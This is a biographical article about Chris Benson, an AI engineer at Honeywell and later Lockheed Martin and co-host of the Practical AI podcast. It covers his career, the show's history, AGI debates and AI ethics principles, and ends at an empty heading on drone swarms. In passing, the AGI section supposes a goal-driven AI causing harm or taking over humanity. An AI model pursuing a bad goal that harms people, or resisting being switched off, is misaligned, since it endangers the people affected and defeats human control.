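# Chris Benson: AI career at Honeywell and Lockheed Martin, and co-host of Practical AI

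## From software development to Honeywell

Chris Benson is a software developer and AI researcher in Atlanta, Georgia. He works for the American defence company Lockheed Martin, where his title is Principal AI / Autonomy Research Engineer, according to his profile on Sessionize, a website for conference speakers. "Autonomy" here means a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Since July 2018 he has co-hosted the podcast *Practical AI* with the data scientist Daniel Whitenack.

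Nobody seems to have written an independent biography of Benson. The available sources are mostly conference speaker biographies, a host page, some slides, notices for local events and interviews in which he talks about himself. Speakers usually write their own biographies, and event organisers rarely check them. Sessionize states that it takes no responsibility for the accuracy of what speakers enter. These biographies are also partly advertisements. The sites of Domino Data Lab, a data science software company, and Changelog Media, the company that launched his podcast, both call him "among the world's most in-demand professional keynote speakers", with no visible source for the claim.

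In sources on Benson's career, unclear dates are a bigger problem than boasting. O'Reilly's *Chris Benson* is the speaker page for a talk he gave at an AI conference on 1 May 2018. The talk summary advertises examples from Honeywell, the industrial company where he then worked, but the biography beside it lists him as running AI ethics strategy at Lockheed Martin. Someone updated the biography but not the summary. A dated slide or on-air remark is therefore better evidence of when he held each job than an undated biography, even though all of them go back to Benson himself.

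The best early document of Benson's career is his set of slides from August 2017, *Deep Learning with Go* (Benson, 2017). By then he had been a developer since the 1990s, had written in Go, a programming language from Google, since 2014, and had a certificate in machine learning from Stanford University. He wrote that he was introduced to deep learning in 1992, before the field had that name, but he turned to neural networks as a profession much later. The introduction was probably limited, since in December 2019 he told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2019), "I'm not a data scientist by background. I'm a software developer."

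Benson's first AI job with a named employer was at Deep Analytics. AITP Atlanta's *Chris Benson*, a speaker biography from a local association of IT professionals, describes him there as a "digital transformation leader and productive disruptor", a title that doesn't make his duties clear. He listed his specialities as deep neural networks, Google's TensorFlow (a free library for building them) and Amazon's cloud AI services. The biography is undated, but in it Benson said he was introduced to AI 25 years earlier. Counting from 1992, that dates it to around 2017, allowing for rounding.

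At that point he was also writing a book, *Deep Learning with Go*. On the August 2017 slides he was more tentative, listing a book and videos "(maybe)" with a well-known technical publisher. The book does not seem to have been published, and his later biographies don't mention it. Packt's similarly titled *Hands On Deep Learning with Go* (2019) is a different book, by Seneque and Chua.

Benson founded the Atlanta Deep Learning Meetup as a free monthly evening event at the Advanced Technology Development Center, Georgia Tech's start-up incubator. The undated notice for the first session, posted on the events website Meetup, offered pizza, a short informal talk called "Introduction to Deep Learning" and a call for volunteers, including complete beginners, to lead later sessions. By August 2017 Benson counted over 900 members, with 60 or more attending each month. Thirteen months later the group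 had about 2,000 members, according to the biography in *Chris Benson talks AI in the Tech Industry at Linaro Connect* (2018). By March 2020 its sponsors included Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, and it is now called the Atlanta AI Developers Group. In several biographies Benson calls it one of the largest AI communities in the world. That claim depends on counting sign-ups, which take one click, rather than attendance, though 60 people on a weekday evening is a healthy turnout for a local group.

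Benson worked at the consulting firm Accenture between Deep Analytics and Honeywell, probably for a short time in late 2017 or early 2018. These dates are inferred from his Deep Analytics biography, which does not mention Accenture, and from his use of Honeywell examples by May 2018. In his September 2018 biography, he described himself as a member of "Accenture's first dedicated AI Team", but in Changelog's *Chris Benson*, the podcast's host page, he was described only as "on the AI Team at Accenture". The second description is safer because Accenture employs several hundred thousand people, and it would be hard to establish which of its teams was the first to work on AI.

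### The case for developers

In these years, Benson argued to audiences of programmers that AI was no longer only for data scientists. His argument was based on how deep learning works.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. In his 2017 slides, Benson explained the training loop. Data passes through the layers to produce an output, which the training program compares with the known correct answer. The program then works backwards from output to input, adjusting the weights according to how much each part of the network contributed to the error, a process called backpropagation. The loop repeats until the network is accurate enough for the job.

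Benson used the example of a face to explain to Software Engineering Daily why neural networks have many layers. A network can build up the concepts of eyes, nose and mouth, combine those into a face, and combine the face with a torso and arms into a person. Each layer works on the output of the previous one. A network trained on many photographs has therefore learned a lot, especially in its early layers, that isn't specific to any particular object.

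Transfer learning takes advantage of this. A developer starts with a network already trained by a company such as Google or Microsoft, keeps most of its layers, adds new ones on top and trains those on a much smaller set of examples. If the task is to spot damaged parcels, the existing layers already detect edges, corners and textures, so the developer only has to train the new ones to recognize which combinations indicate a crushed box.

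Before deep learning, Benson said, a developer who wanted to use machine learning had to understand the algorithms fairly well or find a data scientist who did. Transfer learning let developers "fairly easily level up". He contrasted this with using an API, where the developer's program sends requests to a finished model that a vendor runs. An API was fine if a vendor's model solved the problem, and otherwise developers could use transfer learning. It helped that computing power had become easy to rent, and that most of the tools and some of the data were free.

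This seems right about cost but a little optimistic about skill. Transfer learning spares a developer the giant dataset and most of the computing bill. But the developer still has to work out whether 500 pictures of parcels resemble the parcels that will turn up next winter, and whether the network fails on the cases that matter, and those questions are a large part of a data scientist's job. The older methods were not quite so closed to outsiders either, since free libraries had for years let programmers run them in a few lines of code. Benson's own slides suggest a more modest role for the Go programmer. They quote TensorFlow's documentation, which recommends its Go version for loading models built in Python and running them inside a Go application. That is still real work, and his claim that companies would need developers to get AI into production did not depend on all of them becoming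 model builders.

Developers now mostly use AI by sending requests to large general-purpose models or by giving programming tasks to AI agents. Podfriend lists May 2026 episodes of *Practical AI* about agents as coworkers and the changing role of developers.

Benson called "AI" almost a marketing term whose meaning changes with people's expectations, and said that in 2019 he used it as a synonym for deep learning. He also recalled sitting on a panel of twelve people in the field who gave different answers when asked what AI was.

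He did expect the technology to reach well past programming. In the same interview he brought up generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces candidates, such as pictures, and another tries to tell them from the real thing, so the results keep improving. A painting from such a system had sold at Christie's for what he remembered as about half a million dollars. The interviewer objected that a spreadsheet also extrapolates from data along lines that a person has laid down, and that the painting was more of the same. Benson granted that the technique was iterative, but argued that the idea started in the model, whereas with a drawing program it starts in a person. He then turned to jobs, saying that a marketing agency could keep its designers, run thousands of these networks on supercomputers and sell the output, or do some of both. He did not predict which agencies would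 choose, and said that companies would have to weigh the ethics of the choice as well as the profit.

### Chief Scientist at Honeywell

Honeywell's products include aircraft systems, building controls and industrial automation. Benson worked in its Safety and Productivity Solutions (SPS) division, whose business included protective equipment and warehouse machinery. He was Chief Scientist for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, and according to the Domino Data Lab biography, he was the first at SPS to hold that title.

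Benson probably held the Honeywell position for less than a year. He named no employer on the August 2017 slides, and by late August 2018 he was telling listeners "I'm no longer with Honeywell". He also worked at Accenture between those dates.

O'Reilly's published summary of his May 2018 talk gives the fullest description of how he approached the work. He argued that a company needs a strategy to benefit from deep learning, and that the strategy has to cover business drivers, data acquisition and preparation, model architecture, the choice of algorithm, cloud infrastructure, integration with other services, and delivery. Only two of those seven items concern the neural network itself. He expected deep learning models to become ordinary microservices within a decade, small separate programs that a company's other software calls on, and he expected software engineers to design and deploy them.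 That July he gave the talk again at the Atlanta meetup, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

Benson's colleague Chris DeBellis, a lead AI data scientist at Honeywell, was the guest on the Practical AI episode *Robot Perception and Mask R-CNN* (27 August 2018). Mask R-CNN is a neural network that finds each object in an image and marks which pixels belong to it. A robot that has to pull one carton from a stack needs something like this to detect where that carton ends and the next begins.

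SPS had an obvious use for such robots, since it owned Intelligrated, a maker of warehouse equipment. The day after the episode came out, Honeywell announced a project on AI and robotics for distribution centres with Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. In April 2019 Honeywell (2019) unveiled a robot that unloads lorry trailers on its own. There is no public evidence linking Benson's team to either project, and he had left at least seven months before the unloader appeared.

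The largest claim in Benson's biographies is that he built Honeywell's first dedicated AI team. The September 2018 biography and the Changelog page apply the claim to all of Honeywell, and the O'Reilly page calls the team the company's "very first". The Domino Data Lab version places the team "at Honeywell SPS". Benson told DeBellis on Practical AI that the two of them had been "plank owners" (naval slang for a ship's original crew) of the first dedicated AI team at Honeywell Safety and Productivity Solutions. This version is the most trustworthy because it has a date, it claims less than it could have, and he said it to someone who had been there.

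The company-wide claim is much weaker, because other people at Honeywell were working on AI by 2017. Davies interviewed one of them, Stephen Gold, in *Honeywell’s AI Expert*. Gold had worked on IBM's Watson AI system for most of seven years before joining Honeywell in February 2017 to run its Connected Enterprises business, and he put AI at the centre of his plans from the start. He wanted software that would detect a failing pump or valve before it stopped a refinery, though he thought that industry had too few reliable examples to train such systems and would need years to collect them. Earlier, the engineer *Kingsley Fregene* worked at Honeywell Labs on self-directing aircraft for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and for the US Air Force. Honeywell (2023) describes AI techniques in industry as evolving over several decades, although the company sells industrial AI and so has an interest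 in appearing experienced.

None of this quite refutes Benson. Gold described a plan for a business and did not mention a dedicated AI group, and the aircraft work may not have involved neural networks. If AI means deep learning, as it did for Benson in 2019, his team could conceivably have been the first anywhere in the company. But Honeywell does not appear to have publicly confirmed that or published any account of the team. The evidence supports only the claim he made on air, which was about the one division.

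## How Practical AI began and how Benson hosts it

*Practical AI* began with a Skype call on 3 April 2018 between Benson, who was probably still at Honeywell, and Adam Stacoviak, who runs Changelog Media with Jerod Santo. Stacoviak read the appointment from his calendar when Benson was a guest on the company's main show, *The Changelog*, in a joint episode that Podfriend lists for November 2025. Santo recalled that the new podcast did not yet have a name when the call took place.

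Benson explained in the same episode how the call came about. He listened to Changelog's programmes, thought the company should start one about AI, and wanted to host it with someone else. He wrote to Changelog and then to Daniel Whitenack, who replied that he had just begun talking to Stacoviak and Santo about the same thing. By Benson's account, then, he and Whitenack both came up with the idea. Whitenack wasn't on the episode, but Stacoviak and Santo were, and neither corrected the story.

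Whitenack specialises in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2020 he worked for SIL International, a non-profit that studies and supports the world's languages.

The first episode of Practical AI came out on 2 July 2018 and runs for 35 minutes. In it, Stacoviak and Santo interviewed the new hosts about their experience in AI and data science and their hopes for the show. The recording date is less certain. During the hundredth episode, The Changelog's *Celebrating Practical AI turning 100!!* (August 2020), one of the four men noticed that the company's records listed the recording date as 20 April 2018, more than ten weeks before release. They wondered whether someone had tagged the file wrongly, but they also remembered having to choose music and work out an introduction while Changelog was launching other things, which would explain a delay.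 The April date fits Stacoviak's calendar, since it falls seventeen days after the first call.

Changelog then promoted the show to its existing audience. On 11 July it put the full second episode, an interview with two founders of an AI company, in its main programme's feed as The Changelog's *Putting AI in a box at MachineBox [rebroadcast]* (2018).

### How the hosts met

In December 2019, Benson told Software Engineering Daily that he and Whitenack "were already friends" when they planned the show and had got to know each other in software development. But eight months later, in the hundredth episode, he said they had become friends through the podcast and had first met in person in January 2020. Whitenack agreed in the episode that they had not met before the show started.

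Taken literally, these accounts conflict, but they are consistent if "friends" in 2019 meant people who knew each other online. It can't have meant much more, because Benson had still never met Whitenack in person when he used the word. The 2020 account is the better guide to how close they were in 2018, since both men were present when it was told.

Benson and Whitenack probably knew of each other through the programming language Go. Benson said in the 2025 joint episode that they were "both the data AI people in the Go community at the time". He was giving talks on deep learning with Go in 2017, and The Changelog credits Whitenack with an appearance on Go Time, its podcast about the language. Sharing this unusual combination of interests would explain why Benson, looking for a partner, thought of Whitenack even though they had never met.

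### The name and the hosts' roles

Benson told Software Engineering Daily that the hosts arrived at the name by first deciding what they wanted the show to do. Within a decade, AI had moved from technical magazines to the evening news, and he thought the coverage brought hype, marketing and a lot of misinformation. The hosts wanted the show to explain what the technology could really do and what that meant for everyone else. They would discuss technical subjects but define the jargon as they went, so that, as Benson put it, somebody's grandmother could follow. The show still uses its original slogan, "practical, productive and accessible to everyone".

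Practical AI's trailer names two audiences: practitioners who want to keep up with tools and trends, and "the AI curious". It's hard to serve both at once, because practitioners already know what a neural network is and newcomers don't need a comparison of ways to deploy one, so the show has varied its episodes. In 2020 Whitenack was proudest of the range of guests, from students to Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and of the episodes on AI for good. One of the earliest was about an app that helps African farmers identify diseases in cassava plants from photographs.

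In the hundredth episode, one of the Changelog hosts asked whether the word "practical" had ever held them back. Whitenack said no, because it kept them from always talking about *The Terminator*. Benson said "occasionally". He described himself as the one who wanders into speculative and even philosophical territory, and said Whitenack pulls him back by reminding him of the title. Whitenack said that he struggles in strategy meetings and likes to return to his code editor, but that it is good for him to be pushed out of it now and then.

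Ethics divided them in a similar way. The same Changelog host had noticed that Benson became enthusiastic about the subject, while Whitenack had admitted to a sinking feeling at the word "governance". The speaker who replied was almost certainly Whitenack, since the remark was addressed to him, and he made an engineer's case for ethics. He argued that responsible AI requires a team to record which data went into which model and which predictions came out, and that these records also help the team avoid repeating work. This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't help with the harder question of which systems a company should refuse to build.

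The split still shows in recent episodes. Of the twenty that Podfriend lists from December 2025 to the end of May 2026, Benson hosted four without Whitenack, and Whitenack hosted none without Benson. Benson's four guests were a journalist who had staffed a start-up with AI agents, a former White House adviser on AI, an economist who studies open source software, and a member of Congress. None of them came to talk about how to deploy a model. Scheduling may explain some of this, but it fits how the two men described themselves in 2020.

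### The 2020 conversation about AGI

The best example of the two hosts disagreeing is their discussion in the hundredth episode of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks. The published transcript doesn't name the speakers, but they address each other often enough to make clear who holds each main position.

A Changelog host asked Benson what he meant by saying that AI was moving beyond deep learning. Benson recalled that when the show began in 2018, there was so much news that he and Whitenack struggled to choose what to leave out. A new computer vision algorithm seemed to appear every week, and then the same happened in language processing. By the summer of 2020, big results such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 still arrived, but no longer weekly. Some people in the field were asking whether they had "mined this for all the big new things".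 Benson didn't think they had yet. Two years earlier he would have laughed at talk of another AI winter, a period when interest and funding dry up, but now he thought the question worth answering. He expected companies to spend several years making money from existing methods, and he thought AGI was still a long way off.

Whitenack said that talk of AGI made him cringe, because many people use the term to mean an AI that wakes up and crushes humanity. He found that "inconceivable", at least within his lifetime. Stacoviak wasn't so sure, though he said he was not an insider. Whitenack was more comfortable with narrower signs of progress, such as attention, the technique that lets a model give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A speaker at a major research conference had described it as a step towards more general systems. Whitenack also mentioned that graph neural networks,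 which work on data about linked items, such as a map of who knows whom, topped a chart of fast-growing research topics. He took this as a sign that researchers had already done a lot with the familiar designs and were looking for new ones.

Benson's main contribution was to separate intelligence from consciousness, which he thought people confuse when they discuss AGI. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, then machines were already far along, since some models beat every human at a particular task. But a model can do that without ever having a conscious thought, such as wanting a cup of coffee. He expected AI to reach "tremendous levels of intelligence" many years before any breakthrough on consciousness.

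Benson's view implies that a system could be dangerous without being self-aware, if it were very good at achieving goals and had been given a bad one. This matters for Whitenack's objection. In films, an AI takeover starts when a machine becomes self-aware and turns on people, so a takeover seems far off if self-awareness is far off. Nobody in the conversation made the connection. Another speaker called self-awareness the missing ingredient, and Whitenack moved on to energy.

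His energy argument was that people would ruin the planet before they reached a singularity, because training one leading language model once released as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The well-known 2019 estimate behind that comparison was for an automated search through many model designs, and a single training run released far less carbon. Even with the right number, the argument shows only that progress would use a lot of energy, not that it would stop.

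The hosts worried more about people than about machines. One speaker said the question was what to do when criminals could use tools like GPT-3 and deepfakes cheaply. Another answered that comparing AI to a hammer, which can hang a picture or hit someone, leaves out who owns the technology. The Chinese government was tracking the Uyghurs, a minority, with cameras that guess ethnicity from the way a person walks, and the Uyghurs could not buy that technology the way anyone can buy a hammer.

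These views date from August 2020, and progress has overtaken the forecasts. Deep learning kept producing major advances despite Benson's hint of a slowdown, though his distinction between intelligence and consciousness has held up much better. Whitenack was right that GPT-3 was a familiar method on a larger scale, but he expected its uses to be like earlier ones, "maybe just leveled up a notch". The same line of work led to ChatGPT and then to agents that write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The hosts' episode on Stanford University's AI Index, which Audible dates to 4 June 2026, started from the premise that models can win mathematical olympiads.

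In the 2025 joint episode, Benson also unintentionally gave a reason why the hint was wrong. He blamed the last AI winter on hardware, saying that researchers had many of the ideas by the 1990s but not the chips to run them. By that reasoning, how much computing power companies could bring to a model mattered more in 2020 than the number of new algorithms per week. Santo recalled that around 2019 Benson had lamented on a call that it was too late to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Santo decided that Benson was usually early, bought some, and did well, and Benson admitted that he had been "so wrong."

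### What the hosts have said since

In November 2025 Benson called the present "the coolest moment in human history", because AI, robotics and cheap hardware were advancing together and almost anyone could use them. But he saw something of a plateau in the largest models. He said the improvements between early versions of OpenAI's GPT models had been obvious and later ones less so, and that adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would bring diminishing returns. He thought openly available models had closed much of the gap with the leading ones, and that future systems would use many models and agents working together instead of one that does everything.

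Benson was right about agents, but the plateau was about as brief as the slowdown of 2020. In April 2026, he and Whitenack opened an episode by discussing Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic whose hacking abilities had people worrying about the banks. In the episode notes, they described possible reactions ranging from "We've been here before" to "See ya, cybersecurity!"

Risk has become a regular subject on the show. In the first half of 2026 the hosts discussed audits and the limits of benchmarks with Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents. They also interviewed an engineer who monitors models from the inside to catch unsafe behaviour. In March Benson talked to Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, about AI policy and safety. In May he discussed regulation, job losses and autonomous weapons with Congressman Don Beyer, who is studying for a doctorate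 in AI. According to Podfriend, they also talked about existential risk, consciousness and superintelligence.

In 2020, Whitenack would have responded to those last three subjects by reminding Benson that the show is called Practical AI. He was absent this time, so the interview doesn't show that he has changed his mind. It does show that Benson now treats a takeover as a suitable question for a member of Congress on a show about practical AI, though asking about it doesn't mean he thinks it likely.

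### Growth and independence

The hosts had never made a podcast. Whitenack remembered feeling "like a creeper" when he wrote to strangers on Twitter to invite them on, and many never answered. Benson said he had not understood how hard it is to fill most of an hour every week. He realised how far the show reached when he joined Lockheed Martin and new colleagues told him they listened to it.

Changelog's play counts give a rough idea of the show's growth. An episode from October 2018 has 5,944 plays, one from that December has 6,649, one from January 2021 has 11,042, one from October 2024 has 21,639, and one from 14 February 2025 reached 31,870. These are running totals for single episodes, and a play may be a download that nobody heard, but the audience clearly grew several times over. On Sessionize, Benson calls the show one of the world's most popular and longest-running AI podcasts. The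 show dates from 2018, so "longest-running" is fair, but "most popular" is harder to support because numbers like these are good for a technical podcast but small beside those of the biggest interview shows that cover AI.

The show left Changelog while its audience was still growing. In *A new era for the Changelog Podcast Universe*, Stacoviak announced that from January 2025 the company would focus entirely on The Changelog and stop producing its four other podcasts. The announcement came out on Friday 6 December 2024, going by jvt.me's *Some mixed thoughts on The Changelog Podcast Universe* (2024), a listener's post from that weekend. Three of the four shows ended, and some of their hosts planned successors under new names. *Practical AI* kept its name and moved to its own website under Benson and Whitenack.

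Stacoviak's reason was that running so many weekly shows left no time to try anything new. A reader suspected the real reason was money. Santo denied it in the comments, said the company would probably earn less in 2025 as a result, and blamed the work of producing seven episodes a week. The play counts partly support him, as the February 2025 episode of *Practical AI* had over 12,000 more plays than a Changelog interview released three weeks later. The older episode had more time to collect plays, but a company that only wanted to save money would have had good reason to keep a show with that audience.

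The handover took longer than planned. On the podcast app Metacast, the episode of 24 February 2025 still offers an ad-free version to Changelog's paying members, but the next episode, on 8 March, does not. The break seems to have been friendly, as Benson said later that year that the two shows "remain very close". Changelog also planned a network called CPU.fm to support its former podcasts, but by May 2026 its web address had stopped working, as jvt.me noted.

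Practical AI LLC now publishes the podcast. Podfriend gives the total as 360 episodes. The newest it lists is number 358, from 28 May 2026, and Audible lists two more, from 4 and 11 June.

### Conversationalist or journalist

At the end of the 2019 interview, Software Engineering Daily's host asked Benson how podcasting differs from journalism. Benson said he sometimes felt like an amateur journalist, but he associated journalists with an objective search for the truth, which he admitted he did not always pursue. "I think I probably am more the conversationalist," he said, adding that he likes talking to smart people doing cool things.

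His Sessionize profile now begins with his Lockheed Martin title, followed by "Journalist / Cohost @ Practical AI podcast". He does not seem to have explained the change. He has a better claim to be called a journalist than he had in 2019, because his guests have included a member of Congress, whom he questioned about surveillance and regulation as a reporter would. But the standard he set himself was objectivity, which is hardest to meet on subjects in which his employer, a defence company, has a stake, such as what Congress thinks about autonomous weapons.

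Readers usually expect a journalist to disclose such an interest. In April 2019 Benson gave his title and named Lockheed Martin in the first few seconds of an episode of Practical AI. When he opened the Beyer interview that Podfriend lists for May 2026, he called himself "a principal AI and autonomy engineer" and introduced his guest without naming Lockheed Martin. The episode's web page names the company beside his photograph, so he was not hiding it, but most people listen to a podcast without looking at its web page.

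## AI strategist at Lockheed Martin

Benson joined Lockheed Martin, the world's largest defence contractor, between late August 2018 and April 2019. A podcast listed him at Honeywell in July 2018, and at the end of August he told listeners he had left. In the biography published with *Chris Benson talks AI in the Tech Industry at Linaro Connect* on 24 September, he described his Honeywell work in the past tense and named no current employer. By April 2019 he was naming Lockheed Martin as his employer at the start of his own podcast.

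He probably started after the September biography, since speakers usually mention a new job at a famous company. However, he may have sent the organisers an old biography or been waiting for permission to name the company. A later start would also fit his memory that new colleagues told him they listened to *Practical AI*, which was only eight weeks old at the end of August.

Only O'Reilly's speaker page for the May 2018 conference suggests an earlier date. The biography on that page must have been rewritten after the podcast launched that July, because it mentions the show's thousands of weekly listeners.

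### Titles and work

Benson's first known title at the company was Chief Strategist, Artificial Intelligence, for the "APA Innovation Team" in Rotary and Mission Systems, the business unit that makes helicopters, radars and naval combat systems. The title comes from an undated Domino Data Lab biography, so placing it first is an inference. That biography includes a claim about Accenture's first AI team that also appears in his September 2018 biography but not on the Changelog host page, which lists his other title. It also does not mention AI ethics, which was part of his job by the end of 2019.

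Benson's other title at Lockheed Martin was Principal AI Strategist. He introduced himself that way in the first January episode of Practical AI (2020). Lozowski used the same title in *AI Strategist to deliver keynote at Connected Plant Conference 2020*, which announced him as the opening speaker at a February meeting of the power and chemical industries. Benson had earlier been chief strategist for one team, but the later title names no team, so the change from "chief" to "principal" may not have been a step down. He has since become a research engineer at the company.

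Benson described a strategist's work in a December 2019 interview on Software Engineering Daily. The host asked what he would do about facial recognition if he were the US director of AI policy. Benson avoided the question, replying that the person closest to having that job was General Jack Shanahan, head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Department of Defense had set up to bring AI into its work. He then explained that people in his position start with what a mission requires and consider whether any available tools, such as the convolutional neural networks used to analyse images, would help. They also ask whether the use would be ethical.

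If a rescue crew had to search hours of aerial video for a missing boat, a strategist would want to know whether a neural network finds boats faster than the crew, how often it misses one, and who checks the footage it marks as empty. Benson gave companies similar advice while he was at Honeywell, where most of his strategy concerned things other than the neural network. But at Lockheed Martin the customer sets the mission, and the main customer is the Department of Defense.

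### The AI ethics role

According to his O'Reilly biography, Benson "leads AI Ethics strategy for combat and non-combat missions", from the ocean floor to outer space. In December 2019 he described his ethics role to Software Engineering Daily as being "one of the people that drive that effort". In July 2020, in the Practical AI episode "Practical AI Ethics", he said he led AI ethics for Lockheed Martin.

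He may have been promoted in the first half of 2020 or have been more modest in one interview than in the other. The December version is the safest for 2019, and it allows for the colleagues he mentioned in the same answer.

In December he also said that the work was unfinished. Lockheed Martin was still discussing appropriate uses of AI with the department and other federal agencies, and he was "not going to get out in front of the Department of Defense". He expected to be able to discuss it publicly at some point. When he did, in July 2020, he warned listeners that he would say very little about the company and only what its communications department had approved. He said that Lockheed Martin was fairly far along compared with most organisations, judging by the feedback he had received, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked that.

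### The Pentagon's five principles

On 24 February 2020, between those two conversations, the Department of Defense published *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, which announced five principles it would follow in using AI.

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
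- Traceable: the people involved understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The last two are the easiest to test, since an engineer can check whether an off switch works. "Appropriate" judgement is much looser, because the department decides what is appropriate. Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that the principles stopped short of stronger limits. None of the five rules out any type of weapon.

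There is no public evidence that Benson helped write the principles. According to JAIC's *A Closer Look*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, had recommended principles the previous October, so the recommendations already existed when Benson declined to get ahead of the department. He was presumably waiting to see what it would adopt. Shanahan, the general he had pointed to, was one of the two officials who briefed reporters on the day. JAIC also wrote that the principles would cover "both combat and non-combat functions", which is very close to the wording of Benson's O'Reilly biography. He may have borrowed the phrase, though anyone in defence might naturally use it.

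### What Lockheed Martin has published

Lockheed Martin does not appear to have published any account of Benson's ethics work. The closest thing is a two-page advertisement in the March/April 2020 issue of FCW, a magazine about government technology. Benson signed it with Matt Tarascio, the company's chief data and analytics officer. The advertisement confirms Benson's title and shows that the company let him speak for it on ethics, but it doesn't establish that he led the work.

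In *Building public trust in responsible AI*, Tarascio and Benson (2020) discussed trust between people and machines. They argued that expert players get less out of a machine partner than weaker players do, because experts trust their own instincts and question its advice. Air Force pilots train for years, so they too will sometimes doubt an AI in the cockpit, especially when its advice is counterintuitive. According to Edwards's (2020) summary, Tarascio and Benson's answer was that designers should bring the human-machine interface into training early, so that people learn to work with the system.

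That would help when a pilot ignores good advice, but sometimes the pilot is right to ignore the advice, and training that only builds trust would make bad advice more dangerous. Tarascio and Benson partly allowed for this by separating uses according to risk. They wrote that a wrong prediction about when a part will wear out does limited harm, while other battlefield uses would still need people in the decision cycle. They also wanted secure, unbiased data and continued monitoring for corruption while a model is being trained and once it is in use.

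Tarascio and Benson promised to apply the company's ethical principles to AI, including by understanding "any inadvertent harm to persons, which can often attract disproportionate attention". They may have meant that rare accidents distort public debate about a useful technology, but in an advertisement for a weapons maker, the wording reads as if the problem were the attention rather than the harm.

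### How to write a set of principles

Benson gave his fullest account of AI ethics in "Practical AI Ethics", which the online list *Explore every episode of Practical AI* dates to 14 July 2020. He began by explaining why AI needs its own ethics. He said that deep learning systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may not always produce the same output, and that developers deliberately add randomness when they train them. He was right that training involves randomness, but a finished network that classifies pictures normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

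One of the Changelog hosts gave a better reason a month later, in the hundredth episode. When ordinary software makes a bad decision, someone can ask who wrote the rule, who told them to write it, and which policy was behind it, but that isn't possible with a neural network because nobody wrote the rule.

Benson's method starts with people from across an organisation, including product, legal and personnel staff. They review how it uses AI or expects to, then agree on and define a few words that describe what they want. Next, they compare these with the organisation's existing policies and fill any gaps. After that they need a way to check compliance, a process for when something goes wrong, and tools that fit into the developers' normal work. Benson says an organisation that has only written its principles has "basically just gotten to the starting line".

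The definitions matter because organisations can use the same word differently. Benson noted that Google and Microsoft both list fairness but may not mean quite the same thing by it. One company may also have a principle called privacy while another covers the same ideas under two other headings.

As a test case, Whitenack proposed a self-driving car developed in Sweden and shipped to Australia, where it meets a kangaroo, runs off the road and kills its passengers. Benson applied the Pentagon's list of principles, which he said he worked with a lot, to this case. The car would fail on "responsible" and "reliable", and "traceable" would let investigators work back to the gap in the training data. A set of principles can help organise an investigation in this way, though a good safety engineer would probably have asked the same questions without one.

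Benson defined success as getting the outcomes you expect. That definition accounts for the kangaroo case, but a system can do what its owner expects and still be wrong. For example, the cameras that track Uyghurs, which came up in the hundredth episode, are dangerous because they work as their owners intend.

### Privacy and the choice of values

The difficulty is clearest in Benson's comments on privacy. Whitenack asked about a developer who finds that including a sensitive fact, such as gender, makes a model more accurate. Whitenack thought it wrong to pursue accuracy without considering fairness and privacy, since the data comes from an unfair world. Benson agreed, but said the answer depends on the organisation. He said a technology company could ruin its business by giving up its customers' privacy for performance, while for a satellite spying on a foreign country, "performance wins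 every time".

He is right that a spy satellite can't respect the privacy of its targets. But his reason for a technology company to respect privacy was mostly commercial: customers would object, "particularly if you get caught". The satellite's targets aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. If principles only record what an organisation already values, they don't protect people it has no reason to please.

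In December 2019 he had put more weight on consent. When Software Engineering Daily's host pressed him for a personal opinion on face-scanning cameras in shops and streets, he said it came down to disclosure. Companies get into trouble when they move ahead of what people expect and give them no chance to opt out. This standard works reasonably well for a shop that lets customers pay with their faces, but less well for street cameras, because a person can't easily opt out of walking past one. Benson said he had not found one answer that suited everybody, and urged listeners to decide what they would accept.

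### Borrowing, enforcement and law

By 2020 so many organisations had published AI principles that new ones added little. In the July episode Whitenack described a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that sorted statements by companies, governments and universities into about ten recurring topics, including fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. In the hundredth episode Benson described a call with people from the World Economic Forum, where someone suggested that an organisation should pick one of the hundred great examples already available before creating its own.

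A month earlier he had told Whitenack that organisations design their principles and "don't just pick them". The two remarks are compatible if picking is only the first step. In July he also called borrowing principles perfectly reasonable, as long as the organisation eventually makes them its own. This is sensible advice, since borrowing might save a committee months of working out principles that others have already written.

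The bigger objection is that principles change little if nobody enforces them. Whitenack raised it in July, citing the paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. In the hundredth episode, a speaker compared AI principles to a code of conduct, which is useless without enforcement and hard to enforce without tools.

In reply, the hosts proposed building the principles into the developers' work. Benson distinguished compliance, which is whether a system meets the organisation's values during development, from governance, which deals with what happens when it doesn't. Software can do much of the compliance work. Benson suggested Pachyderm, which tracks the data behind a model, and Whitenack recommended Deon, a free tool that puts an ethics checklist next to the code. A team can adapt the checklist to its company and has to consider each item before ticking it off.

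Tools like these help a well-meaning team that might forget something, but they don't stop a team from ticking every box without thinking, or an executive from overruling the team. Someone needs the authority to halt a project in those cases, and neither host said who that should be. A defence contractor has one outside check that most companies lack, because the Department of Defense can write its principles into contracts and refuse to pay for systems that don't meet them.

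Benson did not think voluntary principles were enough. In July he called the field "largely devoid of legal frameworks", while admitting that some existed, and said that national and international law lagged far behind the technology. On The Changelog in August, he named only Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, and some California laws. The July paper had suggested licensing AI developers as countries license doctors, an idea that scared Whitenack a little. Benson neither backed nor rejected it. He wanted people outside the field to be included in a public debate about regulation, because AI would affect them too.

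The European Union has since passed the AI Act, a binding law specifically for AI, but the act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

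## Drone swarms and Benson's views on military AI

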